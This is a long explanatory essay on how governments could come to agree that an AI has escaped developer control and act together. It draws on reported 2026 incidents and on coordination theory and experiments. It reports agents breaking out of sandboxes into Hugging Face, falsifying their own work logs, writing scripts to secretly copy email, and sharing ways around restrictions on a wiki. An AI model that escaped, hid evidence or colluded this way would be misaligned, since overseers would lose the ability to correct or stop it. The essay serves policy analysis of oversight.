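# Building political consensus that an escaped AI exists and is dangerous

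## What must be agreed about an escaped AI, and by whom?

An escaped AI is one running on machines its developer does not control, so the developer cannot shut it down. Engineers mostly treat escape as a technical problem of preventing it, and of finding and deleting the copies if prevention fails. It is also a political problem, because an AI running on other people's computers, perhaps in several countries, may be stopped only if people who did not build it decide to act. They would have to believe that it exists and that it is dangerous enough to justify the measures needed to stop it. They might have to believe this while specialists still disagree about the evidence.

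The systems in question are AI agents, which work towards a goal through a series of steps with little human involvement, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* lists typical steps such as accessing email, browsing the web, writing code and operating other software. Many agents working together are called a swarm. Every agent runs on a model, which is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy, and developers sometimes run hundreds of copies at once. After an escape, the original may therefore go on running in its data centre while a copy runs on rented servers elsewhere.

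### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping

News reports in 2026 used "rogue AI" for quite different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) proposes four types to distinguish them. Sourbut worried that without clear distinctions people would talk past each other, overreacting to some things and underreacting to others.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage in the trillions of dollars a year but still considers it largely manageable. A breakout happens when an agent gets past the limits of its test or work environment, which engineers call a sandbox. A sandbox is a closed-off computer system, often without internet access. After a breakout, the agent still runs on its developer's machines, so the developer can stop it. After a full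 escape, the developer can no longer stop it in that way. Sourbut's remaining type, insider infiltration, involves AI systems working against an organisation from within and is outside the scope of this section.

An AI agent with permitted internet access can break into a company without breaking out of anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. But the models choosing each step kept running on OpenAI's machines, so the models themselves had not escaped to those servers.

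Few people observe the distinction in ordinary speech. The Indian Express wrote that the agents had "escaped" a secure testing environment. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who also spoke of "the agents that escaped". His larger point was that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure. That fits the definition a United Nations scientific panel on AI presented in September, which describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Loss of control in this sense can happen entirely inside the developer's building. Using "escaped" this loosely is a problem because, if a full escape does happen, officials will announce it with a word the public has already heard several times about events that ended with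 the developer switching something off.

As of late November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a full AI escape. Sourbut wrote on 9 October that full escape remained hypothetical. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts intended to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but the agent never ran them. Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had a run of failures the same month. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected "SI", meaning superintelligence. In the same account, Mullin was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the aviation failure to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed network capacity. IBTimes UK reported that neither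 officials nor the companies had found evidence of malicious AI activity.

No full escape has been confirmed, but this is only moderately reassuring, since an escape could go unnoticed, or a company that noticed one could keep quiet. It also means that everything written about how people would react to a full escape, including what follows, is extrapolated from lesser events.

### Four claims that people can dispute separately

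"There is a dangerous escaped AI and we must act together" sounds like a single statement. It bundles four:

- Existence: an AI is running outside anyone's control.
- Attribution: the AI, and not a person or a state, is behind the harm.
- Danger: the AI is dangerous enough to justify costly measures.
- Response: a particular joint response is the right one.

None of these claims guarantees the next. If a faulty router brings down air traffic while an escaped model is running somewhere, the existence claim is true but the attribution claim for that outage is false. AI can also do harm without escaping, as in 2026, when agents did real damage to outside organisations while running on their developers' own machines.

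Attributing an attack to an AI involves both a question of fact and a question of responsibility, and people often answer the second when asked the first. After Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had incidents of its own, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) objected that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a scholar of technology law and ethics went further, arguing that only humans go rogue. On this view, software that pursues a fixed objective by any route its makers left open is behaving as computer scientists have long expected. Both critics could accept that an agent carried out the attack. But their view makes the problem one of regulating or suing a company, and a listener could easily conclude that no AI needed stopping. That would be a serious mistake with an escaped AI,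 because a company can be entirely to blame for the system and still be unable to switch it off.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss of control over AI into three degrees of danger. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, and compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). The mildest degree, "deviation", covers events too small to reach the economic threshold that the US government uses to mark a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

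The bands do not match the distinction between breakout and escape. A weak model copying itself between a few rented servers would be a true escape but might never amount to more than a deviation, while a breakout by a very capable swarm could do far more harm before its developer stopped it. So a government that has accepted the existence claim must still make its hardest judgement, how dangerous the AI is, perhaps before any serious harm has occurred. Apollo calls a related condition a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and access for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict event. Officials looking for damage at that point would find little.

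AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes how AI safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners agreed that AI agents carried out the Hugging Face attack but disagreed about how dangerous such agents are. The safety researchers largely saw the attack as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and they expect worse as agents improve. The cybersecurity practitioners blamed a company for skipping basic precautions and saw no new milestone in what AI can do.

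They could also disagree about the response, as people who take the risk seriously already do. According to the essay, known methods would have prevented the attack, but controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. It recommends legal liability for companies, more research on control and better standards for how companies run themselves. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, drew a different lesson and called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

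### Whose agreement each response needs

Only the developer needs to be convinced that a breakout has happened, because it can end the agent's processes. In a full escape, the developer by definition can no longer do this. Its agreement still matters a lot, because it knows the model best, can let others study the original, and can stop running the copies it still controls in case they behave the same way.

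The next group is the companies that rent out computing power and carry internet traffic. They can close accounts, switch off servers and block connections, often under their ordinary terms of service. They may not need to settle the attribution claim to do this. A cloud company that sees a customer's servers attacking other networks can shut them down whether a criminal or an AI rented them. But it will not search its whole customer list for copies that are behaving quietly unless it believes that an escaped AI exists and that missing one copy matters, and accepts that it will cut off some legitimate customers by mistake.

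If an escaped AI is running on machines in a country whose companies will not act, the host government has to compel those companies to. Other governments have no legal authority over a data centre in another country, and their remaining options, such as hacking into it, could look like an attack by a hostile state. The host government therefore needs to accept that the AI exists and is responsible for the activity attributed to it, and to believe the foreigners telling it so.

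Major powers need to agree when the response has to be worldwide, such as a simultaneous shutdown of large AI data centres or cutting parts of the internet off from one another. Each power would be giving up something valuable while its rivals might be cheating. Amodei's plan for slowing AI development has a different purpose, but its steps also require cooperation from more and more parties. One company can let in outside evaluators on its own. Common limits on the pace of progress require the whole industry and, where the law gets in the way, government support. A global limit also requires authoritarian governments, and Amodei considers the difficulty of verifying their compliance a serious obstacle. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likewise singled out international coordination as the point where companies would need their government's help, Business Standard reported.

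Voters matter least in the first hours and more the longer a costly measure lasts. A president can order an emergency step without asking the public, but keeping banks, airlines or data centres shut for a month would be harder without public support. In September 2026, with mid-term elections approaching, Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", while the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, Hakeem Jeffries, called the threat "very real". Vice President J. D. Vance said he favoured smart regulation but compared AI companies' pleas for government oversight to a Trojan horse. He distrusts the companies' motives, so better evidence about the AI would not remove his objection.

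Larger responses, then, require convincing more people. Small responses work only at the start, while there are few copies and someone knows roughly where they are. The longer it takes to convince a cloud company or a host government, the more likely it is that the remaining remedy will require the consent of rival powers, who would take longer to convince.

### The response window

The response window is the time after an escape during which a coordinated response could still succeed. It opens at the moment of escape, even if nobody has noticed, so part of it has passed before any argument about evidence begins. The Hugging Face attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, gives a rough sense of how much. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, even though the agents were running on its own machines. The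 window closes once copies have spread beyond what responders can find, or once the AI has gained control over systems that responders depend on. After that, even shutting down the original servers worldwide would fail if a few unnoticed copies remained elsewhere.

The best-known estimate bearing on how long the window for responding to an escape would last is Amodei's. In September 2026 he wrote of his "worry" that within 6 to 12 months, or by some time between March and September 2027, a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote command. He put the potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. His estimate is of when the capability could arrive, not how long the window would last, but it affects the window because responders would need the internet to trace and cut off the swarm that was taking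 it over. If he is right, an escape after that date could leave very little time to respond.

Amodei argues that a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could cause catastrophic damage, and that capabilities are growing ever faster. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several security specialists were unconvinced. Amodei had given few specifics, and he seemed to be extrapolating from agents that were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify thought a takeover of the whole internet was nearly impossible because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched".

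Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, raised the objection most relevant to the window. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run because it uses other people's devices, but a swarm needs models and a great deal of computing power. Companies that sell access to their models can watch for abuse and cut it off, and a swarm that uses freely downloadable models still has to pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If he is right, the window could stay open for a long time, since responders could trace the payments. But an escaped AI is by definition beyond the control of the company that made it, so that company can't cut off its access to the model. Responders would then depend on the owners of the computers to notice whom they are serving and agree to stop.

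A swarm also does not have to take over everything to do great harm. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, also a security company, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. There may therefore be much less time to prevent serious damage than to prevent a takeover. Apollo's bands allow for this difference but do not quantify it. A bounded event can still be contained, potentially at great cost, but the window for doing so narrows and the cost rises over time. A strict event is permanent, so there is a point after which no response works.

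These are all judgements. Amodei presented his as a worry, Lee reasoned from how botnets behave, and Apollo calls its scale approximate. No escape has been confirmed, so nobody has been able to measure a response window.

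## Why does a joint response depend on shared belief?

Governments would not all become convinced at the same time that an AI had escaped, and a convinced government might still wait if it doubted that others would join it in responding. Both problems arise because each government must decide whether to pay for a response to a danger that may not exist.

Suppose a response costs C and would avert a loss of L if the escape is real. If the government puts the probability of a real escape at p, the response averts p × L on average. It is worth its cost when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the action threshold. If shutting down a country's large data centres would cost $40 billion and avert $100 billion in damage from a real escape, the government should act once it thinks a real escape is more than 40 per cent likely.

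These figures are invented, and real governments would disagree about both. A country with many data centres has a higher C than one with few. L depends on how dangerous people think the AI is. An official who fears human extinction will put L so high that a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape justifies acting, while an official who expects a few hijacked servers would not shut down the data centres even if certain that the AI had escaped.

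### Three governments, one set of evidence

Suppose three governments have the same 40 per cent threshold. Before any evidence arrives, a sceptical government puts the probability of an escape at 0.5 per cent, an undecided one at 5 per cent and a worried one at 20 per cent. Investigators then publish server records that are 20 times more likely to turn up if an AI has escaped than if the cause is something else, such as human hackers, a software fault or a hoax.

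The easiest way to update is to write each probability as odds and multiply the first number by 20. The sceptical government goes from 1:199 to 20:199, or about 9 per cent. The undecided government goes from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51 per cent, and the worried one from 1:4 to 20:4, or about 83 per cent. Two of the three are now over the threshold, but the sceptical government holds out. It has raised its estimate eighteenfold by the same rule as the others, so an ally would be wrong to take its refusal for bad faith.

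A second item of equal strength would persuade the sceptical government, raising its odds to 400 to 199, or about 67 per cent, but only if the item is independent of the first. Suppose the server records come from the developer's own logs, and three national agencies each study the logs and report an escape. The sceptical government's estimate should still be close to 9 per cent, because if the logs are forged or incomplete, all three agencies will be wrong together. An agency that has the logs will write much the same report whether or not the AI really escaped, so the reports add little evidence beyond reducing the risk that somebody misread the logs. Multiplying the odds by 20 for each report would wrongly raise the estimate from 0.5 to about 98 per cent. Traffic records that a cloud company in another country collected without the developer's help would be an independent second item.

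If half of the avoidable damage has become unavoidable by the time the second item of evidence arrives, L falls from $100 billion to $50 billion and the action threshold rises from 40 to 80 per cent. The sceptical government, now at 67 per cent, would have acted on this estimate a week earlier but still holds out. Evidence raises p while the closing of the response window lowers L, so a government can fail to act in time even if it makes no mistakes.

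### When one government cannot succeed alone

In the example, each government's response averted the loss by itself. If copies of the AI are running in several countries, a response may work only if enough governments join. Let q be the probability that enough others will join. If a government loses C by acting, whether or not they do, it should act only when p × q × L is greater than C. With the 40 per cent threshold, the worried government, which puts p at 83 per cent, should act only if it thinks q is at least 48 per cent. For the undecided government, which puts p at 51 per cent, q must be at least 78 per cent.

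Each government's q depends on what the others believe, and also on what they think everybody else believes. Philosophers and economists call a fact mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical account of common knowledge in 1969, in a book on how conventions work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student has privately heard that the teacher will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, they all learn that the others know too, though they learn nothing new about the teacher.

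The political scientist Michael Chwe modeled people who will act only if enough others do. His example was a revolt, but the model fits governments just as well. Each participant has a joining number, the smallest total of participants (itself included) at which it would rather act than not, and it knows the joining numbers only of those it talks to. Suppose four governments each have a joining number of three. Together they are more than any of them requires, so a joint response ought to happen.

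Suppose first that the four governments talk in a ring, each with two neighbours. Each government then knows that three governments are willing, itself and its two neighbours. But it cannot tell whether the government opposite is willing, and it knows that neither neighbour can tell whether the other is. So it cannot count on its neighbours to act, and nobody acts. Now suppose the same four links instead connect three governments to one another and the fourth to only one of them. Each of the three knows that all three are willing and that the other two know this too, so they act together. The fourth stays out because it does not know whether the two governments it doesn't talk to are willing.

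For an escape, this suggests that a few governments in close contact could start a response that a wider set of bilateral contacts would not. In Chwe's model, a tight group with low joining numbers can move first, and a second group with higher joining numbers can follow once it can count on the first to act. If every government has a high joining number, small circles don't help, and broad, looser ties build the necessary coalition faster.

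### The electronic mail game

Governments could try to make up for the lack of common knowledge by confirming things privately. One calls another, the second calls back to confirm, and the first confirms the confirmation. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) is the classic demonstration that this can fail completely. Lederman's *Common Knowledge* (2017) sets out a variant that is easy to follow with two governments, North and South, in place of the players.

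Suppose there is an even chance that an AI has escaped, and two governments, North and South, can each shut down their data centres or wait. A government that waits always gets 0. If the escape is real and both shut down, each gains 1. A government that shuts down alone, or shuts down when there is no escape, loses 2. Only North finds out whether the escape is real. If it is, North's computer automatically sends South a message, South's computer automatically confirms it, North's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Every message has the same small chance of getting lost, say 1 in 100, and the exchange ends with the first loss. Each government then sees only how many messages its own computer sent.

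If North's count is zero, there has been no escape, so North waits. If South's count is zero, it has received no message, either because there was no escape, which is almost certain, or because North's first message got lost. So South waits too.

If North's count is one, North knows that the AI has escaped and that no confirmation came back. Either its message got lost, so South's count is zero, or the message arrived and South's confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3 per cent, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. If South's count is zero, South waits. So even if South were sure to act in the other case, acting would give North a 49.7 per cent chance of gaining 1 point and a 50.3 per cent chance of losing 2. That is an average loss of about half a point, so North waits.

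South is in the same position when its count is one. It knows that the AI has escaped and that it received no reply to its confirmation. In slightly more than half of such cases, the confirmation was lost, so North's count is one and North waits. South therefore waits too. The same argument applies to North with a count of two, then to South with a count of two, and so on for every higher count. After a hundred messages, both governments know that the AI has escaped, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many layers, yet neither acts. If the escape were common knowledge, acting together would be rational.

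### How seriously to take the paradox

Many people find this result hard to accept, and Lederman takes that reaction seriously. One may conclude that coordination needs common knowledge, or that the proof's assumptions are wrong because they rule out behaviour that looks plainly sensible. The proof requires each government to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If the governments are only confident enough of these things, they can sometimes coordinate after a limited number of messages.

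The set-up is also unrealistic in ways that matter. Real exchanges end, and Rubinstein himself noted that if both sides know in advance when the messages will end, they can coordinate. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, made messages voluntary and costly. In one stable outcome of their version, only a single message is needed, and both sides act whenever it arrives. In another, both sides ignore messages altogether. *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* attributes the whole result to an unnecessary simplifying assumption. But *Faulty Communication* found that coordination still fails under more realistic timing, and also when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. A round of regional summits, each missing somebody, closely resembles this last case.

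Real officials would not reason through a hundred layers anyway. Lederman cites studies in which people did no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested beliefs. A doubt that arises only at the sixth layer won't stop a minister who loses track at the third. But experiments suggest that people notice the difference between common knowledge and lesser kinds. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues let participants choose between a safe profit from working alone and a larger one that depended on a partner making the same choice. More of them took the risk when the two had common knowledge of the payoffs than when each merely knew them, or knew that the other did. This is a small-stakes version of the governments' problem. It supports the weaker conclusion that common knowledge makes joint action more likely, but doesn't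 show that joint action is impossible without it.

A public announcement gives people a belief, the belief that others hold it, and so on, all at once. In Lederman's example, each student in a class must write down the name of an American state, and all of them win money if they all write the same one (their own state does not count). If the professor tells the class that she grew up in Maine, everybody can be expected to write "Maine". If she whispers it to each student, adding that she is telling nobody else, every student knows the same fact but has no reason to expect the others to use it. The students who hear the announcement don't have to work through an endless list of beliefs, because they were all in the room and could all see that they were.

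An official announcement that an AI has escaped, from a joint body or over a shared hotline, could work in the same way. It would then be common knowledge that the announcement had been made, but not that it was true. If the students had doubted the professor, they would have learned much less from her announcement. Public denials can also become common knowledge. Other governments heard Trump's "HOAX" remark and knew that everyone else had heard it, which gave each of them some reason to lower its q for an American-led response.

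### Acting on slightly different readings

In the electronic mail game, governments are unsure whether their messages arrived. They are also likely to measure the danger a little differently. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, a way of analysing such differences. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied the method to currency attacks, which succeed only if enough speculators sell at the same time.

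If two governments both know exactly how severe the danger is, and this is common knowledge, theory often cannot predict what they will do. Both acting and both waiting are stable outcomes, because neither government gains by changing course alone. The prediction becomes clearer if each government has its own reading of the severity, with a small private error. Some readings are so high that a government would act whatever the other did, and some are so low that it would always wait. If a government's reading falls just short of the level at which it would act alone, the other government's reading will be above that level about half the time. The other is therefore likely enough to act that the first government acts too. The same reasoning then applies to progressively lower readings. Similar reasoning, starting from the lowest readings and moving up, shows when governments will wait. The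 two lines of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and each government acts if its reading is above it.

With two governments, one that is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other is as likely to act as not, so q is one half and the action threshold doubles. Applied loosely to the earlier example, this raises the threshold from 40 per cent to 80 per cent. The worried government, at 83 per cent, is just above it and the undecided one, at 51 per cent, is below it, though either would have acted if it could have solved the problem alone.

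The even-odds rule also shows that joint action fails in the electronic mail game because the loss from acting alone exceeds the gain from acting together. North and South gain 1 by acting together and lose 2 by acting alone, so at even odds acting is a bad bet. If the joint gain were 3, acting would be a good bet, and there would be a stable outcome in which both governments act as soon as a message has got through. So governments could make joint action more likely, without any new evidence about the AI, by reducing the loss to a government that acts first and finds that no other follows.

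Public signals carry extra weight in these models because a government that hears one learns both about the danger and about what everyone else has heard. That helps if the signal is right, but a false alarm leads everyone to respond wrongly together. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested the theory in the laboratory in 2004. Most players used a cut-off, as the theory predicted, whether their information was public or private, and public information made them more willing to act together.

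### When the point of no return is unknown

The governments discussed so far all want the same outcome, but in practice each would also prefer that the others make the effort. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied how this temptation affects a group whose combined effort must reach a certain level to avoid a catastrophe. Their subject was climate change, but they did not tell the participants this, and they consider the results relevant to other dangerous tipping points.

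The experiment involved 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, divided into 40 groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for costly measures. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought returned €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players also had a separate €20, which they could not spend, so that nobody would lose their own money. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

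One set of ten groups knew all the numbers. In the second set, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the tipping point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had chosen.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. All ten groups that faced it avoided the catastrophe, as did eight of the ten fully informed groups. (In each of the two failures, a single player gave far less than pledged.) Uncertainty about the tipping point led to catastrophe in all 20 groups that faced it. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the other four cut its probability only to between 80 and 93 per cent. These 20 groups had proposed buying more chips than the informed groups, about 167 on average against about 150, but they bought fewer than 80.

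The reason is how much one player's contribution matters. When the tipping point is known to be 150 and the nine others have bought 15 chips each, the tenth player's 15 chips determine whether the group avoids catastrophe. They cost €6 and return €0.75, so the player pays a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, a theoretical work on the same problem, that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". But if the tipping point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 return, but the chip costs €1. Each player does better by leaving the purchase to someone else, so the group fails.

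By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible tipping points is narrower than 15.8 chips, so cooperation should break down when the range is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Possible tipping point (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
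|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, catastrophe happened every time. Many players facing the wider range bought their ten cheap chips and stopped, although pure self-interest would predict buying none. The equivalent after an AI escape would be governments that publish warnings and tell companies to check their servers, but leave the data centres running.

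Officials would probably spend much of their time arguing about how bad an escaped AI could be, as Amodei and the security specialists who doubted him already have. In the experiments, doubt about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. The groups failed because they were unsure how much effort would be enough, and hence when disaster would become unavoidable. For an escaped AI, the tipping point is the end of the response window, and its date is surely uncertain by more than 10 per cent either way.

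The encouraging result about harm has a limit. Even the smallest loss in the experiment was €10, nearly twice what it cost a player to help prevent it, but if there may be no escaped AI, the loss could be zero. Helping to prevent a €15 loss had a net cost of €5.25, so it was worthwhile only if the loss was more than 35 per cent likely. A player who thought the catastrophe only 9 per cent likely to be real, like the sceptical government after one item of evidence, would do better to keep the money even if the tipping point were known exactly. Governments therefore need to share the belief that an AI has escaped before they can cooperate despite disagreeing about how bad it is.

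Better information could arrive partway through a joint response. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. The tipping point was $120 or, for most groups, an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Some groups learned after round five that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 barely helped, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions to the level of groups that had known the figure all along. With a tipping point of $120, 70 per cent of these groups would have succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of those that got no warning. There were only ten groups in each condition, so that difference could be chance. Only 20 per cent contributed the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed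 their safety.

After an escape, governments should expect to learn that they have less time than they thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a later experiment with 750 participants, tested a similar situation. Some groups began by expecting a tipping point of around 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was around 150. They gave much more in the second half, but only 28 to 36 per cent of them reached 150, which was not significantly better than the 28 per cent among groups told from the start that the target was around 150. Knowing the exact target from the start helped less when the target was higher. All groups reached a known target of 100, but only 64 per cent reached a known target of 150.

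The players were students and online volunteers playing for small sums, and the games may be a poor model of an escape in one respect. A chip counted the same whoever bought it, so one player could make up for another. Countries can't make up for each other's shutdowns in this way. If one host country leaves its copies running, the AI can spread again, and the other countries may have closed their data centres for nothing. This makes free-riding less tempting, because a government that holds out ruins the result for itself as well, but it makes confidence in the others matter far more. If ten governments must all act, and each is 90 per cent likely to do so independently of the rest, the chance that all ten act is about 35 per cent. A government with an action threshold of 40 per cent would then be right to wait, even if it were certain of the escape.

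## What evidence would an escaped AI leave, and what else could explain it?

Evidence of a real escape might well be weaker than the server records that persuaded the undecided government. Suppose, again using invented figures, that strange network traffic follows nine escapes in ten but also appears in three ordinary weeks out of ten. Seeing it triples the odds of an escape, which raises the sceptical government's estimate from 0.5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. To multiply the odds by twenty, as the server records did, the traffic would have to appear in only about one ordinary week in 22.

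The table sets out six kinds of evidence, with the main rival explanations for each.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who could check it | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The developer | Outside investigators, if the developer lets them in | An authorised test, a software fault, lost or altered records |
| Signs of copied model files | The developer, and whoever hosts the destination machine | Police or intelligence agencies with access to both ends | Theft by a spy or an employee, a routine backup |
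| Computing use and payments | Cloud companies, banks, payment firms | Regulators and police with legal powers | Stolen accounts, cryptocurrency mining, a customer's mistake |
| Network traffic | Internet carriers, cloud companies, victims, intelligence agencies | Other carriers or victims with records of their own | Human hackers with AI tools, a state operation, authorised agents |
| Behaviour of the agents | The websites and companies they touch | Anybody, if the traces are public | Agents following a person's instructions, spam |
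| Messages from the AI | Whoever receives them | The developer, if a message includes something secret | A hoax, advertising, a person using a chatbot |

### Records inside the company

The developer's logs are the richest of these. They can record every command an agent ran and often its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works before acting. But whoever reads them has to consider that an agent may be escaping. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), a Hungarian reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack, describes an alert that OpenAI's security system raised on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, about unusual scouting activity on the internal network. The engineers on duty correctly traced the traffic to tests and let them continue, but the agents in those tests were also breaking out. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal software store, and the staff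 who looked into the outage found agents in control of it.

Other incidents also came to light late. Anthropic announced in late July that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (Wright, 2026) suggests that nobody might have noticed these intrusions if OpenAI had not made its own disclosure less than two weeks earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its routine evaluations had acted against real people and organisations.

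Outsiders who want to check a developer's logs depend on the developer for access. After the Hugging Face attack, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the logs. METR (2026) concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents. According to Qubit, agents had also falsified their own work logs. A gap in the records could therefore mean that an agent or the company hid evidence, or that somebody set up the storage badly. Outsiders with only the remaining logs may be unable to tell which happened.

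### Files, payments and traffic

A record of a model file being sent to an outside machine would be the most direct sign of a full escape. It would show where the copy went but might not show who sent it. A spy, an employee, or a criminal with an employee's password could leave the same record. If investigators seized the destination machine, they could compare the file with the original to confirm whether it was a copy. They would still have to work out whether a person was running it, which greatly affects the response because police can arrest a thief and switch the machine off. If anybody may download the model, a copied file is not evidence of an escape.

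A copy on rented machines also needs somebody to pay for it. The cloud company sees an account, a payment method and a large amount of processor time, which is much the same as it would see if a criminal were using a stolen card to mine cryptocurrency. Payment records are most useful for finding the machine, and investigators can learn little from them about what is running on it.

Traffic at machine speed would not rule out human attackers. In November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an AI-powered tool for probing a network's defences. *FBI Sends Action Alert Warning Cyber Networks of AI Enhanced Security Attacks* (Sundance, 2026), a post on a partisan American blog, quotes the warning. With ARTEX, attackers could go from picking a target to privileged access in under three hours, and one October attack involved attempted logins to more than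 2,250 customer accounts. A victim of that attack would have recorded fast, sustained, automated activity, even though people had chosen to launch it.

### Behaviour and messages

Some behaviour distinguishes AI agents from human hackers. According to Mesazhi's *AI tentoi të depërtojë në faqet qeveritare të SHBA-së dhe Kanadasë*, the non-profit laboratory Transluce studied agents that probed government websites in the United States and Canada. Agents made more than 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education while looking for school statistics. They also made 899 requests to Canada's national archive for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of these included attempts to test the site's security. Few human hackers would do that to get century-old divorce records. Transluce suspected Google's and OpenAI's agents in some cases but could not attribute every case with certainty. The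 behaviour suggested an AI, but it did not show whose AI it was or whether anyone could still stop it.

Outsiders learned more from a little-used German wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts there in which agents shared answers to a timed task and ways around their restrictions. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers who collected the posts could not see the agents' chain of thought, which OpenAI holds, and did not know whether the task was part of training or testing. A wiki moderator had found the messages in June and begun deleting them, SiliconANGLE reported, but the public learned of them only in September. Volunteers then kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

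The sudden drop in posts may be the most useful evidence on the wiki. The researchers believe that OpenAI staff found out and that activity plummeted a day later, probably because OpenAI intervened. If so, the agents were still on machines that OpenAI controlled. Activity that continued after a developer had shut everything down would be strong evidence of an escape, provided that people trusted the developer's shutdown to be complete.

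Messages from an AI are the weakest evidence of the six. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes emails signed "Tenner (the agent)", whose sender invited him to verify its identity on a website. That check would show that whoever wrote the emails also runs the website, which a person could do as easily as a program. An extract from a secret model file would be better proof, since the developer could compare it with the original, but a thief could send the same extract.

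### Warning levels

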